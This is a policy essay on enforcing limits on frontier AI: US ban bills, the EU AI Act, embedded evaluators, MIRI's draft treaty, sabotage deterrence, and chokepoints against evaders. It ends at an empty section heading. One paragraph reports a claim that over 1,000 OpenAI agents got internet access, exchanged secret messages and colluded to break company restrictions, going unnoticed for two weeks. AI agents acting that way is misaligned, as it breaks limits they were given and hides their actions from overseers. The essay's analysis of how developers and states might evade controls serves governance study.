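Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill would permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines as either a system that outperforms humans at most cognitive tasks or a system capable of destroying humanity or stripping it of power.

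Developers would also have to pause work on systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, the same threshold as in the EU. The pause would start immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Developers would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These requirements are much closer to a permit to train than those in the EU Act.

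A further ban covers systems that are not yet superintelligent but have a "precursor" trait, which the bill defines as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that the bill lists six such traits, and that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. The ban includes systems that a company uses only internally. The listed traits include the ability to do the following:

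- automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development
- get around restrictions to hack into computers
- help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive humans
- modify its own functions

The new department would monitor frontier systems at every stage for dangerous capabilities, according to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar published before the bill itself. The department would also supervise the removal of those capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. Since the pause would begin before the department existed, federal prosecutors would presumably have to enforce it at first.

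Individuals could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which normally means the government dissolves the company. The government may find it hard to do this to a developer whose models thousands of businesses use. Dissolving a company also wouldn't eliminate its chips, its weights or its engineers' knowledge, so the department would need to secure the weights before anyone could sell or copy them.

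An earlier bill by Senator Josh Hawley relies on fines. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, developers could not deploy an advanced system without taking part in a federal evaluation programme, and violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. That is about twice the daily rent on 10,000 H100s at $2 an hour each. The table compares the three measures.

| Measure | Before training | Before release | Penalty |
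|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | Notice, if the developer knows the run will pass 10^25 FLOP | Notice and safety duties, but no approval | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (proposed) | Pause above 10^25 FLOP, then a charter and an advance plan | Federal approval | Up to 20 years in prison, dissolution of the company |
| S. 2938 (proposed) | No approval | Federal evaluation | At least $1 million a day |

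Neither American bill is close to becoming law. Hawley's has been in committee since September 2025. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes the Sanders bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, although several employees of leading AI companies have endorsed it. Casar now wants a "skinny bill" in the next Congress that would ban only recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI.

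### Proving a violation

Critics of the Sanders bill focus on its definitions. Reason points out that the bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it. It also argues that the bill would outlaw frontier models already in use, because the sponsors warned when announcing it that today's models can hack into computers and automate AI research. The bill's wording seems to support this objection. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, but a ban on any system able to deceive humans could cover a great many of them.

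A broad ban would let prosecutors charge almost any frontier developer, so enforcement would depend on whom they chose to charge. American judges might also strike it down, as they can any criminal law too vague for people to know what it forbids. Even the better-defined traits are open to dispute. In November 2026 the nonprofit evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company used AI in its research. Reason doubts everyone would agree that this "greatly" accelerates research, but notes that the bill also covers systems that merely "automate" it.

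By the time tests reveal a forbidden trait, the developer has already built the model and possesses it. The bill's criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Criminal recklessness usually means knowingly taking a serious risk, so a developer's own forecasts and safety tests could become evidence against it. Some companies might respond by testing less. Prosecutors could argue that avoiding the tests was itself reckless, but they would have less evidence of what the model could do.

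Violations of a compute threshold are much easier to prove in court than violations of a capability limit, because chip-hours leave records. Developers can also know in advance whether a planned run is legal. But a compute threshold misses dangerous models trained with less compute. The Sanders bill uses both kinds of rule, and its 10^25 FLOP pause would probably be the easier one to enforce.

The sponsors argue that the companies have already agreed in principle to stop development under some conditions. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), Sanders's office cites statements by Meta and OpenAI that they would halt development if their systems outgrew their ability to operate them safely, and a similar commitment Anthropic made in 2023. It says none of them has taken meaningful steps to honor these commitments. Casar adds that other industries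 don't get to regulate themselves according to their own tolerance for risk.

The same press release describes an incident at OpenAI in which more than 1,000 AI agents gained access to the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the incident. A regulator that relies on the developer's reports would have learned of it even later, which is a good reason for the regulator to have its own staff inside the company.

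### Outsiders inside the laboratories

Two developers have recently given outside evaluators internal access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

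OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They publish their findings independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These people could notice things that satellite images and electricity bills cannot show, such as an unannounced model or a plan for a large training run. They could still miss a project, because six people cannot follow everything in a large company, and an assessor who works within an agreed scope might never hear of a project outside it.

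The comparison with bank examiners also overlooks legal powers. Bank examiners work for the government, which can order a bank to change its conduct or close it. The assessors are there because the companies agreed to it, and they can't order anyone to stop a training run. A licence could make their presence compulsory and require them to report violations to the regulator.

*Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a discussion draft in the House of Representatives, proposes a system of outside auditors for AI companies. According to a summary by the Office of Rep. Trahan, the auditors could refer violations to the US attorney general, or to state attorneys general who had signed up to receive referrals. If a company retaliated against staff who reported violations of federal AI law, the draft would entitle them to reinstatement and double back pay.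 That would compensate an engineer for a lost job, but the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers larger rewards, which can make them rich.

The draft would also override state laws that specifically target the development of AI models, so a state could not enforce its own licence if the federal government neglected enforcement. The override would expire after three years.

### Moving abroad

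The EU AI Act covers anyone who places a model on the European market, so a developer cannot avoid it just by moving its headquarters. But a developer can choose not to release a model there. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its Llama models from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation, but it had still trained them and it released them elsewhere.

An American ban on training would give developers a stronger reason to leave. Registering a company in another country takes weeks, and a developer can send its weights abroad in hours. Moving the computing power is harder, because the developer would have to replace the chips it uses in the United States. The US government could refuse export licences for the chips, although the developer might rent some from a provider that already had them abroad.

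Staffing is also an obstacle to moving abroad, because some engineers would refuse to emigrate and Congress could apply the ban to American citizens wherever they work. But a developer can continue without some of its staff, especially if it takes the weights and code. A long debate before a ban would give it time to prepare. To prevent this, a law would have to restrict the export of frontier weights before the ban began.

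Developers would have fewer places to move if other countries passed the same law. The campaign group ControlAI, which drafted a similar British bill, is working with legislators in other countries, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. But bills like the British one rarely become law. The Sanders bill would direct the US government to seek international agreements and to use export controls against superintelligence projects abroad.

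Casar acknowledges that some people, including in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. Marcus (2026), a prominent critic of the AI industry, shares part of that concern in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Marcus wants a federal AI agency and could accept a temporary pause of several years, but opposes a permanent ban by one country alone. A short pause has an enforcement advantage, because a developer that expects to resume work at home in a year has little reason to build data centres elsewhere.

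### Small runs, internal models and published weights

A developer that stops at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP would avoid both the pause in the Sanders bill and the presumption in the EU Act. If efficiency triples each year, a run of that size could match one of today's 10^27 FLOP runs in a little over four years, or in two years at Epoch AI's best guess of a tenfold annual gain. The EU can partly address this because the Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users. In the United States, the ban on precursor traits could apply to developers below the threshold if prosecutors could prove that a model had such a trait.

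Modifying someone else's model is another way to stay below the limits. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Ordinary fine-tuning of such a model would take under 10^23 FLOP, so most fine-tuners would stay well below that limit.

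Keeping a model internal is a better way to avoid the EU Act than the Sanders bill. Recital 97, in the Act's explanatory introduction, excludes models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights. A developer could argue that a model it uses only for research is exempt. The Sanders bill bans possession and internal deployment too, but an agency must learn that a model exists before it can enforce the ban. Since an internal model has no customers who might notice it, the evidence would have to come from staff, embedded assessors or cloud records.

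An order to withdraw a model fails once its weights have been published and thousands of people have downloaded them, because the developer can delete only its own copy. The EU AI Act exempts openly released models from some paperwork but not from the duties for systemic risk. The developer could still be fined, but the model would remain in use. Under the Sanders bill, everyone in the United States who kept a copy of a forbidden model would be breaking the law, but no agency could search that many computers.

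A licence therefore has to take effect before release, and preferably before training. Licensing would also do little about weights published by a foreign developer that has no staff or property in the country. An American company that offered the model to customers would be easy to find and punish, but a private user running it at home would not.

### Why state projects are harder to license

Licences work on established firms because a government can take away their customers, investors, bank loans and permission to operate, and can imprison their executives. Large companies also keep the contracts, payroll files and messages that investigators would ask for. A frontier developer that openly ignored the law would probably lose its cloud provider and many of its staff before a court reached a verdict.

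A licensing law would be harder to enforce against a government's own project. The project would have public money instead of investors, and the government could classify its records, so an employee who exposed it would be committing a crime. The regulator belongs to the same government and may not have clearance to know about the project. The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever builds them. In the United States, courts generally presume that the word "person" in a law does not include the government, so a ban would have to cover federal agencies explicitly.

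The sponsors of the Sanders bill compare its prison terms with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Private individuals can be imprisoned under American law for building a nuclear weapon, but the law has never stopped the US government from building its own. Roll Call reports that Donald Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". A president who sees superintelligence as a prize might want to ban private developers from building it while leaving the government free to do so.

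Licensing laws are harder to enforce against foreign state projects than against foreign companies. An American court could fine a Chinese company that has offices or customers in the United States, but a military laboratory in China has neither. The European Commission could bar such a laboratory's model from the European market, but the laboratory may never have meant to sell it. Only the Chinese government could question the engineers or stop their work, and it would be the developer.

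## A treaty body: MIRI's draft agreement

A national licensing law cannot stop a foreign government's own AI project. To stop such projects, governments would have to accept limits on themselves and let rivals verify their compliance. Scher and colleagues at MIRI have drafted a possible treaty for this, with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. They say they are not policymakers and don't know international law well, and they expect negotiators to rework the details.

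The agreement would halt progress towards superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely, which the authors think could take decades. People could keep using existing models.

### Who decides and who acts

An Executive Council would run the agreement. Its first members would be the United States and China, and it could admit others later. The council could act only if all its members agreed. Below it, a Coalition Technical Body would keep the registers of chips, choose the inspection methods and propose changes to the limits. Either council member could veto the technical body's decisions. The body's director-general could tighten a limit immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

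The technical body would be useful because it could apply one rule at once to all the physical chokepoints, such as ASML and cloud providers, through the governments with jurisdiction over them. It would own no factories or data centres and have no police, so it would not be a physical chokepoint itself.

| Chokepoint | What the agreement settles | Who enforces it on the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Chip factories | Which plants may make AI chips, and possibly how many a year | The host government, with inspectors watching production |
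| Chip and machine sales | Which countries may buy | National export-control agencies |
| Data centres | Where large clusters may be and what they may run | Domestic authorities and inspectors |
| Developers | Which training runs may start | National regulators, with American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Researchers | Which research is banned | A national agency in each member country |

The agreement would close some gaps that a single country cannot. A developer could not escape an American ban by moving to another member country. Members would have to give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, even within their own borders, and update their registers of large clusters every 90 days, with serial numbers where available. If servers were shipped to China in unmarked boxes, as in the Supermicro case, their absence should show up in the next register update.

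Taiwan is a difficult case because it makes most of the world's AI chips, but neither the United States nor China recognises it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying its arrangement for nuclear inspections. Taiwan does not belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear sites under a three-way agreement with the United States.

### The training limits and the 16-chip rule

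The draft forbids training runs above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must first submit its code, its data and an estimate of the computing involved. Two on-site inspectors, one American and one Chinese, must then both approve the run in writing. The run may use only methods on an approved list, and the technical body can pause it. The body can also allow larger runs for purposes it considers safe, such as self-driving cars or medicine.

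The draft agreement sets a stricter limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of an existing model. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had published the weights of many of them. Nobody can withdraw the models with published weights, but inspectors could still try to prevent large modifications to them.

All of this depends on keeping unmonitored training small, so members would have to put every cluster above 16 H100e in a declared site. If each H100 does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, 16 of them would reach 10^22 FLOP in 18 days and 10^24 FLOP in about five years. Scher and colleagues give 7.3 days and two years because they assume the chips run 8-bit operations at half their peak speed. Their figures are the safer basis for a rule, since the draft counts every 8-bit operation in full.

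An unmonitored cluster could thus take only weeks to enter the range that requires approval, but it would take years to reach the level at which training is banned. MIRI accepts this. The limit on further training is less well protected, since 16 H100s could reach 10^23 FLOP in six months, or in 73 days on MIRI's assumptions. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares a cluster of this size with one at a well-funded university laboratory. Such a laboratory could break the rule by modifying a published model, without owning enough chips to be monitored.

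Some critics find the 16-chip limit too strict. A limit of 64 would spare more small users, but a cluster at the limit could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 15 months instead of five years.

The draft's deadlines also need to be revised. Article V gives members 120 days to find and register every cluster above the limit, but MIRI's timetable for the search allows two years for the smallest ones. Under the shorter deadline, many governments would be in breach for months only because they had not found every small cluster.

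No chip limit would help if superintelligence needed very little computing. A reader responding to MIRI's explanation of its thresholds thought 10^20 FLOP might be enough, which 16 H100s could perform in under five hours. That is an extreme case, but better methods would reduce the computing needed.

### Restricting research

The draft restricts research as well as hardware. The restrictions cover work on better training methods for general-purpose models, training across unmonitored sites, forms of AI other than machine learning, better AI chips, and better ways to make those chips. The technical body would ban some of this work and monitor the rest. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted if it did not advance AI's general abilities. Members could not fund, teach, publish or host banned research anywhere.

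Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but consider it unavoidable. If the computing needed for a given capability keeps falling to a third each year, then after four years 16 H100s could do in about three weeks what now takes them five years. Eventually home computers would be enough, and Scher and colleagues don't want governments to monitor those. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the Transformer design alone cut the computing needed about sevenfold. A very different kind of AI might need far less computing from the start.

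To enforce this part of the agreement, each member would set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers working near the forbidden areas and punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview former AI researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. MIRI estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Officials could plausibly keep track of that many people, but the top AI conferences draw about 70,000 people, and millions more know the basics. MIRI admits that a few people working on a new kind of AI with ordinary computers might go unnoticed.

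There are precedents for controlling knowledge, though not very comforting ones. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment it was produced, even by a private citizen. The Supreme Court has never decided whether this violates free speech. It might have done so in 1979, after *The Progressive* tried to publish an article on the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case. A gentler example is the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, which paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work. MIRI's draft would offer AI researchers something similar.

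The ban could also slow alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. People who prefer a monitored build-up, as in Plan A, argue that researchers learn most from studying more capable models and can use them as assistants. Scher and colleagues reply that early AI assistants may be unable to solve the hard problems, or may be untrustworthy. Nobody knows whether there is a useful range of models that are stronger than today's but still controllable. If there is, the ban would seriously set back this research. The draft leaves some room to explore that range, because the technical body may authorise larger training runs for safety evaluations.

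Another difficulty has grown since MIRI wrote the draft. In August 2025, MIRI thought existing models could not contribute much to building superintelligence, so inspectors could let people use them fairly freely. METR's finding that AI has sped up Anthropic's progress casts doubt on that. If existing models can do banned research, inspectors must check what people ask the models to do as well as which models they run. MIRI warned that this would require more invasive controls.

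### When a member is suspected of cheating

Under the draft, a government that suspects another member first asks for an explanation. The accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it. The accuser can also ask for a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a suspected site. Once the council approves, the host must let inspectors in within 24 hours, and officials may meanwhile search people and vehicles leaving the site. Each country would receive at most 20 such visits a year. New START allowed 18, but its inspectors went to known bases, while inspectors under this agreement might have to choose among thousands of suspicious buildings.

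Even this timetable could be too slow to stop a run at a large site. Ten thousand H100s could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in three days, before the accused government had to answer. With 1,000 chips, the run would take about a month, so inspectors would have a reasonable chance of stopping it. A late discovery would still be useful if the limit is well below the danger point, as intended, because the violator would need many times more computing to build something dangerous.

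If the council finds a violation, it can impose extra monitoring, make the country give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend stronger action. But the council decides by consensus, so under the draft the United States and China could each veto an inspection on its own territory and any finding that it had broken the rules.

The draft takes the idea of challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has a better rule for deciding whether they go ahead. An inspection proceeds unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council votes to stop it. Even so, no government requested one in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because publicly accusing another state would hurt the accuser politically.

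Scher and colleagues defend the structure by arguing that no agreement can work without both powers, and that neither will join one that goes against its interests. Under their draft, the veto would not keep information from either government, because the technical body must pass everything it learns to both, and each would run its own verification using its intelligence agencies.

The veto also does not prevent a response, because Article XII lets any member with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence take "protective actions" without the council's permission. Except in an emergency, the member should first try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those fail, it may sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or destroy them by military force. It must publish its reasons, name its targets and state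 the conditions under which it will stop. The other members promise not to retaliate. The council then reviews whether the action was proportionate, though here too the United States or China could veto criticism of itself.

In practice, the two powers could jointly discipline a smaller member through the council, but the only check on either of them would be the other's willingness to act alone. Smaller countries would have to accept inspections under rules they could not change, though they could suggest amendments.

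The legal basis for using force is also shaky. The draft cites Article 51 of the UN Charter, which recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers disagree about how far this right covers attacks that have not yet begun, and training a model is not obviously an attack. Members could agree not to treat a strike as aggression, but this would not bind non-members.

### Deterrence by sabotage

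Some strategists think the threat of sabotage could work without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed "mutual assured AI malfunction". The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers don't attack each other because both would be destroyed. If one state tried to gain dominance through superintelligence, its rivals would disable the project, first with covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, by bombing its data centres. No state would try, because it would expect this response. They think this largely describes the situation already, because AI projects are easy to sabotage.

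A major advantage of this kind of deterrence is that governments don't have to sign anything or admit inspectors. But each government would have to judge for itself when a rival's project had become dangerous. If it waited too long, it could lose its chance to stop the project, and striking too early might start a war over a harmless data centre. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would reduce the danger by having governments build data centres away from cities and make clear how they would escalate. In April 2025 the MIRI Technical Governance Team, the group behind the draft agreement, published a post on the changes the plan would need in order to meet the conditions for deterrence.

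An attacker also cannot sabotage a site it has not found, and a developer that trains one model at several sites can carry on after losing one. MIRI's draft would make the threat of sabotage more credible by gathering chips in a few declared sites, where they are easier to watch and, in a crisis, to destroy. It would also define violations in advance and give an accused government a way to prove its innocence. The treaty keeps sabotage as a last resort, so the two plans differ mainly in how much happens before anyone uses it.

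### What followed nuclear violations

The nuclear record shows how slowly governments can respond even after they know of a violation. In 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection in North Korea after intelligence pointed to undeclared plutonium. North Korea refused, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, thirteen years after the IAEA's demand. The UN Security Council then imposed sanctions, but North Korea kept its weapons.

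Iran has faced almost every response on MIRI's list. The Security Council imposed several rounds of sanctions and lifted most of them after Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015. By then Stuxnet, a computer worm reportedly built by the United States and Israel, had destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges. In June 2025 Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and the United States did the same nine days later. These measures delayed the programme but did not settle the dispute over about two decades.

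Iraq faced the most powerful inspectors because it had just lost a war. After 1991 a UN commission oversaw the destruction of its weapons of mass destruction. When Iraq stopped cooperating in 1998, the United States and Britain bombed it.

In all three cases the IAEA could report a violation but had to leave the response to governments, as would the technical body in MIRI's draft. The targets were also much weaker than the countries punishing them. Nobody has tried to enforce an arms agreement by bombing the United States or China, and a threat to do so would be hard to believe because both have nuclear weapons. Enforcement between the two would depend less on the threat of attack than on each side's fear that if it broke the agreement, the other would abandon it and start racing too.

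### Countries that stay out

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next competitor might need a couple of years to catch up. A few holdouts could therefore undo the agreement, and the fear of being overtaken could keep other countries from joining.

The MIRI Technical Governance Team replies that a holdout would struggle to get chips. If China, the United States and their close allies were all members, it would be a long time before any outside country could produce advanced AI chips. Members would refuse to sell a holdout chips or chipmaking machines. Its existing chips would gradually wear out or become obsolete, and inspectors would stop it from training models on rented chips in member countries. This is a good answer for most countries, but it does not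 work for one that already has hundreds of thousands of chips, so the team considers it vital for such countries to join.

Countries that join would get access to monitored computing power for permitted uses, and poorer ones would get help paying for inspections. Those that stay out would face import bans on their AI services and restrictions on raw materials, followed by sanctions. If a holdout came close to superintelligence, members could sabotage its project or seize its hardware.

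Researchers are harder to contain than chips. If even a few leading researchers moved to a country outside the agreement, its AI programme could gain a great deal. MIRI's team proposes warning them that they risk arrest for banned research wherever they do it, discouraging them from travelling to such countries, and paying for safer jobs at home. A democracy may find it hard to use people's knowledge as grounds for stopping them from emigrating. The team admits that research outside the agreement could eventually cancel out the members' advantage in computing power, but expects this to take many years for a country with few chips.

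A member that leaves would be more dangerous than a small country that never joined, because it might take a large stock of chips with it. The draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing country must hand over or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. A government leaving to build superintelligence would have a strong reason to keep them. MIRI mentions stronger safeguards, such as switches that let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters, or placing important data centres in third countries, but leaves them out of the draft. Supporters of Plan A say that a long halt often broke down in their war games, which is unsurprising without such safeguards.

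### Enforcement inside China

A treaty would also depend on how each country enforces it at home. *A Narrow Path*, a plan for 20 years without superintelligence, relies on national regulators that are independent of politicians. China's regulators answer to the Communist Party and have enforced AI rules unevenly, often in short campaigns.

Local officials may also have reasons to protect violators. During China's clean-air campaign of 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported pollution and disabled monitoring equipment to protect their factories. This changed only when Beijing sent its own inspection teams. AI companies and large data centres bring a province investment and prestige, so its officials might be equally tempted to warn them of inspections or to delay the inspections.

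MIRI's draft is less exposed to this problem, because American inspectors would be at the declared sites and American intelligence agencies would look for undeclared ones. China's civil nuclear industry also suggests that regulators don't have to be independent to be effective. Its regulators sit within Party-led ministries, yet they work with IAEA inspectors and have a good record by most accounts. If Beijing wanted the agreement to succeed, its control over companies and provinces could make enforcement easier than in the United States, where companies could challenge the rules in court.

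It is less certain that Beijing would keep wanting this. China still needs foreign chips and chipmaking tools, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the countries that supply them. That reason will weaken as China's own chip industry improves. The United States already has the same problem, since it leads in AI and would give up the most by stopping.

### Political will and present diplomacy

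Scher and colleagues concede that neither government is worried enough to sign such an agreement. MIRI replies that political will often seems absent until it suddenly appears, perhaps after a crisis or a near miss. That is true of some treaties, but it doesn't show when or whether it will happen here. Scher and colleagues argue more persuasively that states would prefer mutual restraint to a race if they believed that a race could kill everyone and that others would stop too. Inspections can help convince states that others will stop, but not that a race could kill everyone.

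MIRI doesn't expect governments to adopt the whole agreement at once. It suggests that the United States and China begin with a joint declaration on responsible AI, including a promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Each country would also start tracking the chips within its borders and researching verification. Next, the two would set up hotlines, exchange confidential reports on their most powerful systems and notify each other of large training runs. They would negotiate binding limits and test the inspections only after these steps. The two governments took one small step of this kind in 2024, when they agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons.

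In November 2026, governments were still far from agreeing to binding limits. On the 9th, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States and China, which would have to take the first step in MIRI's plan, did not sign. Two weeks after the signing, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

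## Which chokepoint stops firms, non-state groups and states

Each chokepoint works well against some evaders and badly against others. A cloud provider can stop a start-up's training run in minutes but cannot stop a military laboratory that owns its chips. Halting chip production would gradually cut off that laboratory's supply of new hardware, but it would not affect a company this year if it already has enough chips.

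### The chokepoints side by side

The sizes in the last column are only rough guides, based on different kinds of evidence. The figure for declared data centres, for instance, comes from the worked example of a site with 10,000 H100s.

| Chokepoint | Who must comply | Speed of effect | Main evasion route | Size at which it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-making | ASML, TSMC, three memory makers and China's own chip industry | Months to years, because existing chips keep running | Stockpiling beforehand, or a rival supply chain | No lower limit for new chips, but no effect on chips already sold |
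| Chip distribution | Server makers, distributors and buyers in many countries | Immediate for a blocked sale, years for an investigation | Front companies and forged papers | Single schemes have allegedly moved tens of thousands of chips |
| Cloud | Companies that rent out large clusters | Minutes | Shell companies, several providers at once, or owned chips | Orders below the limit (about 760 H100s in the US rule) |
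| Declared data centres | Owners of large sites | Hours to cut the power, years to develop good checks on what chips compute | Forbidden work declared as something else | Secret runs that use up to about a fifth of a site's chip-hours |
| Developers | Some tens of frontier companies | Days for an order, years for a fine | Moving abroad, or keeping models internal | Runs below the threshold (10^25 FLOP in the EU Act and the Sanders bill) |
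| Treaty body | Governments, above all the United States and China | Years to negotiate, then days for each inspection | Secret state sites and vetoes | Hidden sites below about 10,000 H100e, or up to 100,000 if a state conceals them |

The fast chokepoints work only if the evader has a landlord, a licence or an address. Restricting chip-making affects everyone who needs new hardware, but slowly. A government that wants results both this year and in ten years therefore needs at least one fast chokepoint and one slow one.

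### How researchers sort evaders

Ansari's three tiers of evader (companies, well-resourced non-state groups and states) concern attacks on the chips themselves. A non-state group could use commercially available equipment to extract secrets from selected chips. A state laboratory could rewire a chip's circuits, but Ansari considers it implausible that even a state would do this to thousands of chips one by one. Controls inside chips might therefore work better against a large state project than against a small group with a few dozen chips, unless the state had tampered with the chips at the factory.

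*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) sorts potential evaders by how visible they are, distinguishing secret state projects, established developers that mostly obey the law, and rogue academics with few resources. Scher, the lead author of MIRI's draft agreement, lists 28 possible checks and expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to work best against secret projects. For known companies, he prefers automated checks, such as software that scans their code for banned research.

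The ratings in the draft agreement show a similar contrast between a government searching its own territory and one checking a rival. Scher and colleagues rate police stings and offers to buy chips as very useful for finding domestic clusters of 100 H100e or fewer. For checking another government, they give stings no role and rate purchase offers as only somewhat useful. They rate whistleblowers as somewhat useful at home and very useful abroad. These ratings are untested judgements, but they make sense because police have many ways to investigate a warehouse in their own city, while a foreign government may learn of a military site only if someone talks.

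### An established firm that wants to keep training

A frontier developer needs tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, several hundred specialists, and investors or customers to pay for them. It cannot hide these for long, because it signs power contracts, files financial statements and recruits in public. A legal order to the developer should therefore be the first measure to stop it. If the managers ignore the order, a cloud provider can close the firm's account, or officials can cut off the power at a site the firm owns.

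Controls on chip factories would take a while to affect a firm that already has enough chips. With 660,000 H100-equivalents (H100e), roughly what xAI had at the end of 2025, the firm could pass even the loosest proposed limit, 10^27 FLOP, in five weeks with its chips running at half their peak speed. Satellite surveillance would also do little to stop the firm, because the locations of its buildings are already well known.

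A firm's best escape is to move to a country outside the agreement. Chip distribution then becomes the main obstacle, because the firm would need export licences to take its hardware along. A firm can also oppose the rule openly. The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects companies in non-member countries to undercut those that bear the cost of compliance, which would give firms a reason to lobby their own governments against joining. For a large company, open opposition would probably work better than hiding a data centre.

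A small team inside the firm might still continue banned research without permission. Scher suggests that at least five employees from different divisions regularly sign a statement that no such research is under way. This is cheap and makes it harder to confine a cover-up to one team, though he thinks it would fail against a highly competent evader.

Scher also guesses that making frontier research a crime would cut effort on it to 1–10% of its former level. If that applied evenly to the roughly 5,000 technical staff at the leading companies, the equivalent of 50 to 500 people would remain. That group could still matter if it included many of the few hundred people MIRI considers critical, but it would matter much less without the companies' chips.

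### A group with money but no state

Many criminal or ideological groups could afford to break the strictest limit, 10^24 FLOP, because renting that much computing costs about $1.1 million. At the loosest limit, 10^27 FLOP, it costs about $1.1 billion. Very few groups could spend that much on one training run without attracting attention, so the price alone would prevent many violations.

The group has to expose itself when it obtains chips. If it rents them, the cloud provider's identity check should stop it first. If it buys them, it must deal with sellers who may be informants or police officers. Scher would also use stings in recruitment, with officers posing as a secret project to catch researchers willing to join one. A non-state group cannot issue genuine passports to its front men or order a bank to keep quiet, so every new supplier and employee adds to its risk of being caught.

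Scher and colleagues think location tracking through software updates would also add security against non-state groups but would not withstand a determined state. Bundling the update with security fixes would give owners a reason to install it.

A developer licence is useless against a non-state group, because the group will never apply for one. Satellites would help little, because a cluster of 300 H100s, enough to pass 10^24 FLOP in eleven weeks, draws about 0.4 megawatts, which is normal for a mid-sized commercial building. Stopping the chip factories would raise the price of second-hand chips but leave plenty on the market. The treaty body would help only if it got national police forces to look for such groups.

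None of the chokepoints reliably stops a group that does research instead of large training runs. Scher cites a finding by his MIRI colleague Peter Barnett that developers came up with about half of the new methods in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, using less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. That is less than one standard server, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. He expects such researchers to make progress slowly, if at all, unless they find an entirely different approach to AI.

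### A state with its own spies and power stations

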